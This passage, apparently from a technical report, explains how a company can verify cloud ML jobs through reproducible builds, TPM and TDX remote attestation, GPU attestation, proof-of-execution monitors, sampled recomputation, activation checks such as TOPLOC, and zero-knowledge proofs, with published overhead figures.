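The company can instead calculate the values from the software before any machine runs it. A unified kernel image makes this easier, because it combines the kernel, its initial file system and usually its command line in one file. According to the UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry*, the measurements of this file in register 11 should be easy to calculate in advance, since they depend only on its fixed contents. Keylime, an open-source system for checking machines remotely, has a tool that builds a list of expected hashes for the files that IMA measures.

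These calculations still start from an image that somebody built, and the builder could have added something to it. A reproducible image removes much of this doubt, because anyone who builds it from the same source gets the same bytes.

1. The company lists the source code, compiler and packages by digest, and sets a fixed date for all files, since build tools often insert the current time.
2. Two people build the image on separate machines and compare the digests.
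3. If the digests match, a program works through the boot sequence from zero and calculates the expected value of each register.
4. The approvers put these values in the signed policy.

An intruder would then have to compromise the shared source or compromise both builds in the same way. Lacko and Švenda used NixOS, a Linux distribution, because they could rebuild old releases reproducibly and compare many boots of the same software. The company cannot rebuild closed software, such as a GPU driver supplied only as a binary, so it can only pin the digest.

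Some registers also contain values that differ on every machine. Register 15, for example, can include the machine's identification number and a measurement of its disk encryption key. These values can't be predicted from the image, so the policy should not require a single value for that register. Instead, the verifier can replay the register's log and check each entry by type, accepting any identification number but rejecting unexpected types of entry.

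## Authenticating the environment record with hardware

A verifier can replay an event log and compare the result with the register values, but those values come from a machine the hosting provider controls. A dishonest provider could run any software and send the values that a clean machine would have produced. Remote attestation prevents this because the hardware signs the register values with keys that the provider cannot normally extract.

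### The parties

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) gives standard names to the parties in remote attestation. It is RFC 9334 from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical specifications for the internet.

| Role | What it does | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The confidential virtual machine that runs the fine-tuning job |
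| Verifier | Compares the evidence with expected values and gives a verdict | A program on the company's own server |
| Relying party | Acts on the verdict | A server that holds the key to the encrypted tickets |
| Endorser | Vouches that the hardware produces reliable evidence | Intel |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected values | The company's approvers, and Intel for its own components |

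In the background-check model, the attester sends the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier, much as an employer checks an applicant's references. In the passport model, the attester sends the evidence to the verifier and shows the resulting verdict to as many relying parties as it needs to. The company runs both the key server and the verifier, so it can combine them in one program.

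### One attestation on Intel TDX

Intel (2023) describes the procedure for TDX in the manual for its attestation libraries. In the running example, the procedure takes place before the job receives any tickets.

1. The verifier picks a new random number, called the challenge or nonce, and sends it to the virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine computes a digest that covers the challenge, places it in a free field of 64 bytes, and asks the TDX module for a report. This module is the Intel software that isolates virtual machines from the host.
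3. The TDX module fills in the virtual machine's measurements, including MRTD and the four run-time registers. The processor adds the module's own measurements and protects the report with an authentication code, which it computes with a secret key.
4. The virtual machine passes the report to the quoting enclave, a small Intel program that runs in an SGX area on the same computer. The enclave checks the authentication code and signs the report with its attestation key. The result is the quote.
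5. The virtual machine sends the quote and the event log to the verifier.
6. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates back to Intel.
7. It compares the contents of the quote with the expected values and returns a verdict.

The authentication code in step 3 would be no use to a distant verifier, because the same secret key creates and checks it, so anyone who could check the code could also forge one. The quoting enclave can check it locally and then add an ordinary signature, which outsiders can check with a public key.

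```
Intel's root certificate
    certifies the platform's key
        which certifies the attestation key
            which signs the quote
```

The platform's key depends on the individual processor and its firmware's security version, so the signature shows that the machine has at least the patches named in the certificate. In February 2026 Intel published a specification for an extension that adds quoting to the TDX module, so newer machines may handle step 4 differently.

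### What the verifier has to compare

Intel's verification library checks the certificates, looks for revoked ones, and confirms the signature, the security version and the identity of the quoting enclave. A quote that passes shows that a virtual machine is running under TDX on a genuine platform. The library does not check what the virtual machine contains, and a provider could put anything in it, so the company has to check the contents itself.

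| Part of the quote | What the company requires |
|---|---|
| MRTD and RTMR[0] to RTMR[2] | The values in the company's policy |
| RTMR[3] | An event log that gives the same value and whose entries all match the policy |
| Debug flags | All zero; Intel advises against giving secrets to a virtual machine in debug mode |
| Free data field | The digest that the verifier expects, including its own challenge |

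The verdict can be more detailed than yes or no. When Intel publishes a security update, the library reports machines without the update as out of date. A company whose provider needs a month to patch its servers can accept that status for 30 days and then reject it.

The verifier also needs current copies of Intel's revocation lists and version information. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, one central cache can serve many machines and does not need TDX itself. If the cache cannot reach Intel for long enough, its copies expire, and a verifier that fails closed will reject healthy machines.

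AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP. The AMD processor signs an attestation report, which is equivalent to the quote, and the report's launch digest corresponds to MRTD. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud* that SEV-SNP has no counterpart to the run-time registers. On an AMD machine, a start-up program covered by the launch digest could instead hash `train.py` and put the hash in the report's free data field. Schambach and colleagues use a kernel module for this purpose, so their design doesn't depend on either manufacturer's registers.

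### Binding a quote to the job's files

The free field exactly fits a SHA-512 digest, so it can hold the digest of a statement of any length. At the end of the September job, the virtual machine could write the statement below, shown with shortened digests.

```
{
  "challenge":  "9b4e",
  "inputs":     {"tickets-clean": "7be2",
                 "base-model":    "19d0",
                 "train.yaml":    "0f6c"},
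  "outputs":    {"tuned-model":   "c41f"},
  "public key": "e07d"
}
```

The virtual machine hashes the statement, requests a quote with that digest in the free field, and sends the statement and quote to the verifier. The verifier hashes the statement and compares the result with the field. A match shows that the virtual machine described in the quote made this claim about these files. The job needs a similar quote before it starts, for a statement with the outputs left blank.

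The challenge prevents the provider from reusing an old quote. Without it, the provider could save September's quote and send it in October, after an administrator has installed a kernel that copies the tickets. The signature, certificates and registers would all be correct because the quote is genuine. With a challenge, the verifier checks for a digest that covers a number it has just chosen, and the old quote can't contain that digest.

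Leaving the public key out of the quote allows a different attack. The provider runs an approved virtual machine next to an altered one. The altered machine contacts the key server, forwards the challenge to the approved machine, and returns the resulting quote. The quote is fresh and correct, but the server is connected to the altered machine and would send the secrets there. To prevent this, the approved machine creates a key pair in protected memory and includes the public key in its quote. The server encrypts its reply with that key, so only the machine that produced the quote can read it.

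The verifier still needs the challenge when the quote contains a public key. If it accepted an old quote because the key was good, it would not know whether the virtual machine had since added entries to RTMR[3].

An auditor who reads the quote a year later did not choose the challenge and cannot tell when the job received that challenge. The company can solve this by including the latest root of a public transparency log in the challenge, because nobody could have known that root before the log published it. If the company then enters the quote in the log, the root and the new entry show roughly when the machine produced the quote.

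The hardware signs whatever 64 bytes it receives. A malicious program could report that it read `tickets-clean` without opening it, so the statement is only as reliable as the program that wrote it. The verifier should therefore compare the registers before relying on the statement. Even an approved program can change after launch, which the next section discusses.

### Releasing a key only after a valid quote

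Attestation serves as a check before use if a job must pass it to read its inputs. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that stores an encrypted machine learning model in its devices and releases the key only to a device that passes attestation. The company can likewise encrypt its tickets and release the key only to a job that passes attestation.

1. It encrypts `tickets-clean` on its own server with a new random key and copies only the encrypted file to the rented disk.
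2. The virtual machine starts without any secrets and contacts the key server.
3. The server sends a challenge and receives a quote that covers the virtual machine's public key.
4. If the quote passes and the policy allows this job to use this dataset, the server encrypts the data key with the public key and sends it.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the tickets in protected memory and checks their digest before training.

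An administrator can bypass an ordinary check by deleting the line of code that calls it, but skipping this check leaves the file unreadable. Step 5 is still necessary because the provider could replace the current file on the disk with an older encrypted one if the company had used the same key for both.

This works only for private inputs. `base-model` is public, so the provider can start a job on its own copy without asking for a key. That job would lack the company's tickets, and if it ran on different software, its quote would not match the company's policy.

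The server bases its decision on the machine's state when it releases the key, and it cannot take the key back. If an intruder takes over the virtual machine an hour later, the machine still has the tickets. The company could limit the damage by encrypting the data in several parts and asking for a new quote before releasing each key.

Anyone who controls the key server can give the keys away. Schambach and colleagues therefore run their server in a TEE, and users attest it before sending it their policies. Each policy names an individual virtual machine, which the server marks as attested so that the provider cannot start a second copy and obtain the same secrets.

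### Adding the GPU

The processor's quote does not cover the GPU, which does most of the calculation. Schambach and colleagues describe how a program in the virtual machine checks an NVIDIA Hopper GPU.

1. The program sends the GPU a challenge.
2. The GPU returns its measurements and the challenge, signed with an attestation key that it created when it started. A device identity key inside the chip signs the attestation key.
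3. The program checks the certificate chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
4. It reads the versions of the driver and the GPU's firmware from the report, and downloads NVIDIA's lists of expected measurements for those versions.
5. It accepts the GPU only if every measurement matches.

NVIDIA supplies these expected values, and an old version may match its own list perfectly. The company should therefore set a minimum version too.

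Data still has to travel between the processor and GPU over a connection that the host can reach. The two chips agree on a secret key through a protocol called SPDM and encrypt everything they exchange with AES-GCM, which also detects changes. The encrypted data passes through bounce buffers, which are areas of ordinary memory that both chips can access. If an intruder alters `base-model` there after the processor has hashed it, the transfer fails instead of loading altered weights onto the GPU.

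Two genuine reports do not prove that the two chips are working together. A provider could connect an unprotected GPU to the approved virtual machine and forward the GPU challenge to a protected one in another rack. The program in the virtual machine therefore has to confirm that the device key behind the report is also the one that authenticated the encrypted link. It then adds the digest of the GPU's report to its statement:

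free field = SHA-512(challenge, public key, GPU report, inputs, outputs)

A verifier that accepts the processor's quote can now be sure which GPU report the approved program checked, and that the program checked it for this challenge.

### Many GPUs and many machines

Birkholz and colleagues call a machine with several attesting parts a composite device. One part, the lead attester, collects the evidence from the others and sends it to the verifier. In a server with eight GPUs, the virtual machine can be the lead attester and list all eight GPU reports in its statement. The verifier should require eight different device identities, because otherwise one genuine GPU could produce all eight reports.

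The GPUs also exchange data directly with one another over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. They encrypt this traffic too in the server that Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested for *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

A larger job might use 16 such servers, with 16 processor quotes and 128 GPU reports. If every server checked every other one, the job would require 16 × 15 = 240 whole-server checks. The passport model requires only 16, because a central verifier checks each server once and signs a certificate for its public key. The servers accept connections only from servers with these certificates. Each certificate should name the job, so a properly attested server from another customer's job cannot join. A replacement for a failed server has to pass the same check before it receives any data.

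The connections between servers can be a bottleneck. Network cards normally read a GPU's memory directly, but Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this. Data must instead go from the GPU to its server's CPU, across the network to the second server's CPU, and then to that server's GPU. On their machine, the encrypted path between CPU and GPU carried about 10 GB per second and could use only about one CPU core per GPU for encryption. A new standard, TDISP, should eventually let GPUs and network cards exchange data inside the protected area, but their system did not yet support it.

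### Measurements on NVIDIA Blackwell

The overheads reported for PAL\*M did not include the overhead of the TEE itself. Asad and Grunseid measured this on a server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell) GPUs. They ran each job with TDX and the GPUs' confidential mode on, and again with both off. In the table, overhead means lost throughput for serving and extra time per step for training. SGLang is a widely used program for serving language models.

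| Job | GPUs | Configuration | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving Qwen3-8B | 1 | Standard SGLang | 34% to 39% |
| Serving Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1 | Standard SGLang, without overlapping work | 1.7% to 2.8% |
| Serving Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | Patched SGLang, ten combinations of input and reply length | Median 1.2%, at worst 6.5% |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 4 | Patched SGLang, replies of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
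| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | The same | 2.8% to 3.6% |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | Replies of 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| Training a model with 41 billion parameters | 8 | 16-bit numbers | 13% |
| Training the same model | 8 | 8-bit numbers | 24% |
| Training a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters | 8 | Tuned settings | 11% |

The large overhead in the first row comes mostly from software. SGLang normally copies each new token to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. The patch moves the copying to a separate worker, which restores the overlap.

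Each instruction that the processor submits to the GPU also takes longer, 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a test with another serving program, vLLM, generating one token for each of eight requests took about 185 submissions:

185 × (15.7 − 3.45) microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

This agrees with the measured delay of 2.28 milliseconds per step, which accounted for the entire one-third loss in throughput. Software can avoid much of the delay by recording a series of instructions once and submitting them together. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

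The overhead of encryption is harder to reduce for traffic between GPUs. Encryption slowed NVLink transfers by 10% to 18%, and training needs many of them. The overhead is larger with 8-bit numbers because the calculations take less time while the GPUs still exchange as much data. The headline range that Asad and Grunseid give for training, 10% to 13%, excludes 8-bit training. If the company's fine-tuning job of 7 hours and 40 minutes had the same overhead as the 16-bit test, it would take about an hour longer.

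Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, so an independent repetition would be useful. Most of their MiniMax results come from single runs, which varied by about two percentage points, although the figures for long replies come from repeated runs. They did not measure how long attestation and start-up take, or test any job across several servers. On an older H200 GPU, Schambach and colleagues found throughput overheads of 35% to 63% for Llama-3.1-8B, which were largest at small batch sizes. The company should therefore measure the overhead on its own configuration before budgeting for it.

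In confidential mode, NVIDIA's profiler stops tracing GPU programs so that it cannot leak protected data. The environment trace must then rely on records made by the part of the job that runs on the CPU.

### What a valid quote leaves open

A quote identifies software but doesn't show whether it is secure. If the approved kernel has an unnoticed security hole, every register matches and an intruder can still get in. Intel's version check covers the processor's firmware and the components that create quotes, but not the kernel or Python libraries. The verifier's software can also be faulty. In August, Intel (2026) announced a medium-severity flaw in its quote verification library, which could return too little detail for a customer's security check.

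The company also depends on the manufacturers, Intel and NVIDIA, which design the chips, certify their keys and publish the expected values for their own components. A manufacturer that certified a false key, by mistake or under pressure, could make a fake machine pass, and the verifier could not detect this from the quote.

TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt memory, which protects against someone who removes a memory chip and reads it elsewhere, but their manufacturers don't guarantee protection against active hardware tampering. Researchers with physical access to servers have extracted attestation keys, and anyone with such a key can sign convincing false quotes. Physical access therefore matters, but a standard quote doesn't show where the machine is. Birkholz and colleagues mention the remedy of trusting only a list of individual devices known to be in a secure place. This suits a company that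 owns its servers better than one that rents them.

### Proof of Cloud

Rezabek and colleagues try to prove that a confidential virtual machine is running in a particular cloud provider's data centre. Their method, Data Center Execution Assurance, combines Intel's quote with a quote from the server's TPM. The cloud provider certifies the TPM's key to show that the TPM belongs to one of the provider's machines.

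Checking the two quotes separately would not be enough. An attacker could run the virtual machine on a server at home, where physical attacks are possible, and forward the TPM requests to a rented server in a real data centre. Both quotes would be genuine, but they would come from different machines. Rezabek and colleagues call this a mix-and-match attack, and they describe a way to prevent it on a server whose host software the cloud provider does not manage.

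1. When the server starts, an Intel feature called TXT measures the host's software into registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM. This software includes a virtual TPM, a program that provides TPM functions to the virtual machine.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those registers hold the approved values. The physical TPM signs a statement that links this key to its own.
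3. The confidential virtual machine puts the digest of the virtual TPM's public key in the free field of its Intel quote.
4. The verifier checks both quotes, their challenges, the digest of the key and the provider's certificate. It also confirms that the boot measurements in the two quotes agree.

The certificate identifies the server, and the key in step 3 ties the virtual machine to it. Matching measurements alone cannot identify a server, because two servers with the same software have the same values. If an attacker changes the host software in the data centre so that it answers requests from outside, registers 17 and 18 also change and the signing key stops working. The protection therefore seems to depend on the approved host software refusing such requests.

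Rezabek and colleagues formally prove that their protocol resists an attacker who controls all the host's software. The proof assumes that the processor and TPM work as designed, that nobody tampered with them before delivery, and that the cloud provider certifies only machines in its own buildings and does not attack them physically. They argue that a provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain from such an attack. This economic argument is weaker for a small, little-known host than for a large cloud company.

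The method is therefore most useful when different parties operate the service and own the data centre. If the company's hosting provider rents its servers from a large cloud, the company can check that its tickets are on the cloud's machines and not in the provider's office. But when the company distrusts a provider that owns the data centre, the proof only shows that this provider controls the machine. The prototype also does not cover GPUs.

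Rezabek and colleagues report a total time of about 0.6 seconds, which matches their figures for a cloud virtual machine. Their slower results, from bare-metal servers and a physical TPM, add up to about 1.9 seconds. Either delay is small for a job that lasts hours. Availability is a bigger obstacle, because Google Cloud was the only provider they found that supported both the managed and the bare-metal versions.

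Network timing can give a rough location without the provider's certificate. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how long a rented B200 server took to answer computers at known places. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so the nearest computer's round trip of 0.79 milliseconds set a maximum distance:

½ × 0.00079 s × 200,000 km/s = 79 km

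Combining the answers from 168 computers placed the server within 44 km of its claimed site. A host can delay its answers but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a quick answer is evidence that whatever sent it is nearby, though it may be a relay for a GPU somewhere else. Alpay and Alpay try to detect such relays by measuring small differences in memory timing that distinguish one GPU from another, but they tested only five GPUs, each a different model, and say that the method suits cooperative hosts. They consider hardware attestation stronger wherever a GPU supports it.

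## Evidence that the stated operation produced the output

Suppose the company starts serving `tuned-model` on September 2, and the quote from its virtual machine matches the policy. On September 20, a customer gets a strange reply. A new quote would probably match the policy too, because the registers change only when software adds a measurement, but neither quote would show that `tuned-model` produced the reply.

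The weights may have changed since the machine loaded them. *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, gives two examples of attacks that attestation at launch cannot detect, loading a malicious checkpoint and corrupting the weights in memory. The routing may also change. Many services keep several models ready and use a program called a router to send each request to one of them. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, cite attacks that manipulated such routers without altering the models or the code, so the wrong model can answer even when every measured file is intact.

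A provider may also save money by switching models. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 gave outputs statistically incompatible with the reference weights. Such a mismatch does not prove fraud. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that an honest provider can use the right weights and still differ from the reference in its serving software, tokenizer or numerical routines.

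The company can check that a particular model produced a particular output by monitoring the program while it runs, repeating part of the calculation, or asking for a mathematical proof.

### Proof of execution with EVOLVE

A proof of execution shows that a requested operation ran and that nothing else wrote its output. Researchers developed the idea mainly for microcontrollers, the small chips in devices such as sensors, where extra hardware can monitor the memory. A confidential virtual machine keeps the host out but has no such monitor inside, where all the code can reach the same memory.

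Chantasantitam and colleagues' system, EVOLVE, adds the guard in software. Before deployment, a compiler extension rewrites the program so that a monitor handles all writes to memory outside the stack (the area that holds a function's local variables) and all indirect calls, which jump to a function whose address the program looks up as it runs. The monitor is part of the virtual firmware, which the TDX module measures at launch, so a verifier can tell from the quote that the monitor was present.

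The memory has separate sections for the input, the output, the monitor and each model. Another section holds four execution flags, which only the monitor can change.

| Flag | Value at the start | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Begin | 0 | Becomes 1 when the monitor starts the requested operation |
| Finish | 0 | Becomes 1 when the operation returns |
| Writes | 1 | Becomes 0 if the program tries to change the input, the monitor or the flags, or if code outside the requested operation writes to the output |
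| Calls | 1 | Becomes 0 if an indirect call leads to another operation, or into the protected area by an entry point that is not on the approved list |

Suppose the company also has two small classifiers, `sort-small` and the more accurate `sort-large`, that decide which team should handle a ticket. Both are in the same virtual machine. A request for `sort-large` would go as follows.

1. The company sends the ticket, the choice of `sort-large` and a fresh challenge.
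2. The monitor confirms that `sort-large` exists and stores the input. It allows only that model's section to write the output, assigns the library that both models share to `sort-large`, and sets the begin flag to 1.
3. The model runs. At each monitored write or call, the monitor looks up which sections the instruction came from and leads to.
4. The model writes its answer, "billing", to the output section.
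5. The monitor sets the finish flag to 1 and releases the library. It puts measurements of the input and output, the four flags and the challenge in the free field of the attestation report, and the hardware signs the resulting quote.
6. The company checks the quote in the usual way, and accepts the answer only if all four flags are 1.

If an intruder uses a bug to divert the request to `sort-small`, an indirect call into that model's section sets the calls flag to 0. The writes flag also falls to 0 when `sort-small` writes the answer. The main text of the EVOLVE paper says that the monitor blocks this write, while the appendix says that the write goes ahead. In both cases the company sees the flag and discards the answer.

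The rules protect the input, the output, the flags and the monitor, but they do not mention writes to a model's weights. A bug that altered the weights of `sort-large` before the model ran might therefore leave all four flags at 1. The company seems to need read-only memory for the weights as well.

#### What EVOLVE proves and costs

Chantasantitam and colleagues formally verified the monitor's basic checks. They wrote these in F\*, a programming language that lets people prove that code meets its specification, and translated them into C. One proof covers the test start ≤ a < end, which decides whether address a lies in a section. Another shows that a result passes only if every flag is exactly 1. The proofs do not cover the rest of the monitor, and they rely on the F\* tools, the translation and the C compiler being correct.

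The prototype ran two kinds of classifier on an Intel TDX machine. Each request took 1.07 times as long on average with decision trees, and 2.13 times as long with multi-layer perceptrons, which are simple neural networks. A monitored write takes about half a microsecond regardless of the model, so the relative overhead depends on how much the model computes between writes. In the worst case, a request took 3.73 times as long, but the largest absolute delay was under two milliseconds. The paper calls the end-to-end overhead negligible because its total of about three seconds includes starting the virtual machine. For a service that is already running, the per-request figures are the relevant ones.

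The largest of these workloads occupied 29 MB. A language model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 16 GB, about 550 times as much. It would also need a GPU, and EVOLVE cannot detect writes that happen there. NVIDIA's drivers need an operating system kernel, but the prototype runs programs directly on the virtual firmware without one. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

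### Recomputing a random sample

A verifier that cannot watch the GPU can repeat some of its work. The odds work as they did for rerunning a random share of cached stages. If the provider falsifies a fraction f of the steps in a training job, and the verifier picks k steps independently at random, the chance of catching the provider is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of steps falsified | 30 samples | 300 samples | 3,000 samples |
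|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.8% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 1% | 26.0% | 95.1% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 25.9% | 95.0% |

The length of the job does not appear in the formula, so 300 samples work as well for a million steps as for ten thousand if the same share of steps is falsified. But sampling is weak against rare cheating. If one false step in a million is enough to do harm, 3,000 samples have only a 0.3% chance of finding it.

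The provider must commit to its results before it learns which steps the verifier will check. Otherwise the provider can do those steps honestly and falsify the rest. The verifier also needs the model's state before each sampled step, the batch of data and any random numbers used, so that it can rerun the step from the same starting point. Early proof-of-learning schemes, in which a trainer offers records of its training run as evidence that it did the work, proved vulnerable to forgery.

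The formula assumes that a check always recognises a false step and never rejects an honest one. In practice, honest machines disagree.

### Why honest results differ

The order of additions can change a sum, as explained in the section on environment traces. GPUs change this order for many reasons, and *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists the scheduling of operations, the type of GPU, the version of NVIDIA's software and the way a program divides a model among several GPUs. Programs also rearrange formulas to run faster.

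The worst errors come from subtracting nearly equal numbers. In bf16, a common 16-bit format for language models, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 therefore gives 1 after rounding:

(1 + 0.003) − 1 = 0

(1 − 1) + 0.003 = 0.003

Two machines can follow a correct procedure and still get different results, with one returning exactly zero and the other a nonzero value. Small values are affected more than large ones. Requiring every bit to match would reject honest work, so the verifier has to allow a tolerance. A tolerance that is too small still rejects honest providers, while one that is too large leaves room for cheating.

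### Private training on older GPUs

Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, apply sampled recomputation to differentially private training, which limits the influence of each example and adds random noise so that the finished model reveals little about any one person. The noise also makes the model less accurate, which gives a trainer a reason to leave it out and claim to have added it. The company would have this incentive if it had promised its customers that nobody could recover their tickets from `tuned-model`.

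Many GPUs have no TEE, but a TEE on an ordinary processor is slow at training. Ge and colleagues divide the work between them.

1. The GPU computes how each example in the batch would change the model, limits the size of each change, and sends the average to the TEE.
2. Once the average has arrived, the TEE makes a secret random choice, with a 10% chance of checking this step.
3. If it checks the step, it puts a recomputation in a queue and lets training continue.
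4. The TEE releases the seed for the noise. Both sides add the same noise and update their copies of the model.
5. After the last step, the TEE issues a certificate only if every queued check has passed.

The seed comes after the average so that the GPU cannot choose an average that cancels the noise.

To choose the tolerance, Ge and colleagues measured the differences in honest pilot runs. Most were tiny, but a few were more than ten times larger, often because rounding changed how strongly the GPU limited one example. They therefore use two levels of checking. The TEE first recomputes the step with 32-bit numbers. If the difference is small, it accepts the step but adds the difference to a running total, and stops the job if the total becomes too large. If the difference is larger, it repeats the calculation with 64-bit numbers and applies a second limit. It allows only a certain number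 of these exceptions. Changing the GPU family requires a new calibration. They aimed to stop at most one honest run in 1,000, but estimated the rate on a fresh run for only one model.

If the TEE checks each step with probability 10%, 50 clearly false steps all go unchecked with probability 0.9^50, so the TEE catches at least one with probability 99.5%. For a job of 15,000 steps, the sampling formula gives almost the same answer, 99.3%, with f = 50/15,000 and k of about 1,500.

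On language tasks, this checking added between 4.4% and 14.9% to training time. Training entirely inside the processor's TEE took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on the GPU. Raising the rate of checks to 15% increased the worst overhead to 30.2%, because the TEE could not keep up. The language tests used versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa with at most a few hundred million parameters, and fine-tuned only a small part of each. Image models were harder to check, and even a 5% rate added 30.6% to training time on one of them.

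Ge and colleagues deliberately tolerate fewer than 50 false steps. They tried three attacks that push the private model towards one trained without noise. With 50 false steps, accuracy or text quality rose by less than one point on every task except one, where it rose by about 2.3 points. They also found no measurable increase in what an attacker could learn about who was in the data. All three attacks aimed to improve the model. A trainer who wanted to expose one person could do much more damage, and their theorem allows the privacy loss to grow by a factor of hundreds in that case. The argument for tolerating a few false steps therefore depends on the trainer wanting a better model, and it does not hold for a malicious trainer.

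### Checking a model's answers

Checking an answer by recomputation takes fewer resources than checking a training run. A language model needs a separate pass to generate each token, but a verifier that already has the whole answer can process all its tokens in one pass.

TOPLOC uses this to check a provider's activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes. The last layer of Llama-3.1-8B produces 4,096 numbers per token, so storing them all for 32 tokens would take 262 KB.

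1. After every 32 tokens, the provider picks the 128 largest of these numbers, because rounding affects large values least.
2. It finds a polynomial that passes through the 128 positions and values, and sends the coefficients. These take up 258 bytes, including a small number that the verifier needs to decode them.
3. The verifier runs the claimed model on the question and the answer, and finds the 128 largest numbers in its own result.
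4. It compares them with the values from the polynomial. A computer stores such a number in two main parts, an exponent that gives its rough size and a mantissa that gives its digits. The verifier counts the exponents that differ, and measures the differences between mantissas where the exponents agree.

For bf16, Ong and colleagues allow 38 mismatched exponents out of 128. Their measurements show why that number works.

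| Comparison | Mismatched exponents out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on different GPUs, or divided differently among them | At most 20 |
| Same model with different software for attention, a central step in language models | At most 28 |
| Threshold | 38 |
| Same model with a hidden instruction added to the prompt | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after studying their error statistics, so errors could occur with a new model or GPU. They also found only a small margin between 16-bit and 8-bit calculation, and a provider might well be tempted to use 8-bit for the savings. Small changes to a prompt or to the weights are also harder to detect.

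A provider can also generate the answer with a small model and then run the claimed large model over it once to get the right activations. TOPLOC cannot detect this because a match shows only that the claimed model processed the text, which another model may have generated.

*DiFR* (2025) checks how the provider chose each token. Language models usually pick tokens at random according to calculated probabilities. If the provider uses an agreed random seed, the verifier can predict nearly every token. A provider that uses another model or lower numerical precision will soon deviate from these predictions, so the check should expose an answer written by a smaller model. The provider sends only the answer. A second version compares activations and needs far fewer tokens.

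Studies of such methods often report an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen false answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The number of false alarms still depends on the threshold for flagging an answer, so an AUC is not an error rate.

| Method | What the verifier receives | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
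| TOPLOC | 258 bytes for every 32 tokens | No errors in its own tests |
| SVIP, which trains an extra model to recognise genuine activations | About 20 KB per token | Accepted 3% of false answers and rejected 4.4% of honest ones, according to Ong and colleagues |
| DiFR with tokens | The answer, made with an agreed seed | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit quantization, within 300 tokens |
| DiFR with activations | Compressed activations | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit quantization, with two tokens |

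*IMMACULATE* (2026) compares the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. Its tests include replacing a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with an 8-billion-parameter one, and using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

All of these methods need the provider's cooperation. A customer who receives only text has less evidence. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a simple text classifier detected quantization almost perfectly on Llama-3 with 70 billion parameters, with an AUC of at least 0.99, but did no better than guessing on the version with 8 billion. If customers send special test questions, the provider can recognise them and send only those to the right model, which *Ventor-QTest* calls adaptive selective routing. It is safer to check a random sample of ordinary requests after the provider has answered them.

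*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC in this way while training a language model partly on computers its developers did not control. The verifiers could check work up to 100 times faster than the other computers generated it, and could save more time by checking only a random sample of batches. Contributors earned rewards for honest work and received penalties for failed checks. If the verifiers check 1% of batches, a cheater's loss from being caught must be more than 100 times what they save by cheating on one batch for cheating to be unprofitable on average.

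### Zero-knowledge proofs

The company can recompute answers from `tuned-model` because it has the weights, but its customers do not have them and the company may not want to share them. A zero-knowledge proof would let the company convince a customer, without revealing the weights, that `tuned-model` produced a given answer.

1. The company publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that fixes them without disclosing them.
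2. It rewrites the model as an arithmetic circuit, which is a long list of additions and multiplications on whole numbers.
3. For each reply, it computes a proof that the committed weights turn this question into this reply.
4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the question and the reply.

Someone with realistic computing power has practically no chance of producing a valid proof of a false result. The customer doesn't need to trust a chip maker or choose samples, and doesn't need to allow a tolerance because whole-number arithmetic gives the same result on every machine. However, the proof applies to the circuit rather than the original model, and the circuit rounds the model's numbers and may approximate some of its functions. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) point out in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that users have to trust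 that the circuit represents the model faithfully. The circuit also reveals the model's architecture, so they suggest that a regulator could check the proofs privately and issue a certificate.

A proof of training shows that a stated algorithm, applied to a committed dataset, produced a committed model. It does not show that the data was accurate or fair. The company would also have to connect this proof with the proof for each reply, and both should refer to the same commitment. Otherwise, the customer knows that somebody trained a model correctly and that some model wrote the reply, but not that they are the same model. Connecting the proofs is difficult because systems for training and for inference often round numbers differently. Balan and colleagues found one system, ZKAUDIT, whose proofs link directly.

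#### The gap between raw and processed data

A proof of training usually starts from data that has already been prepared. In the running example, it would start from `tickets-clean` and would not show how the company produced that file from `tickets-raw`. The proof would still be valid if the company had dropped every complaint about one product while preparing the data.

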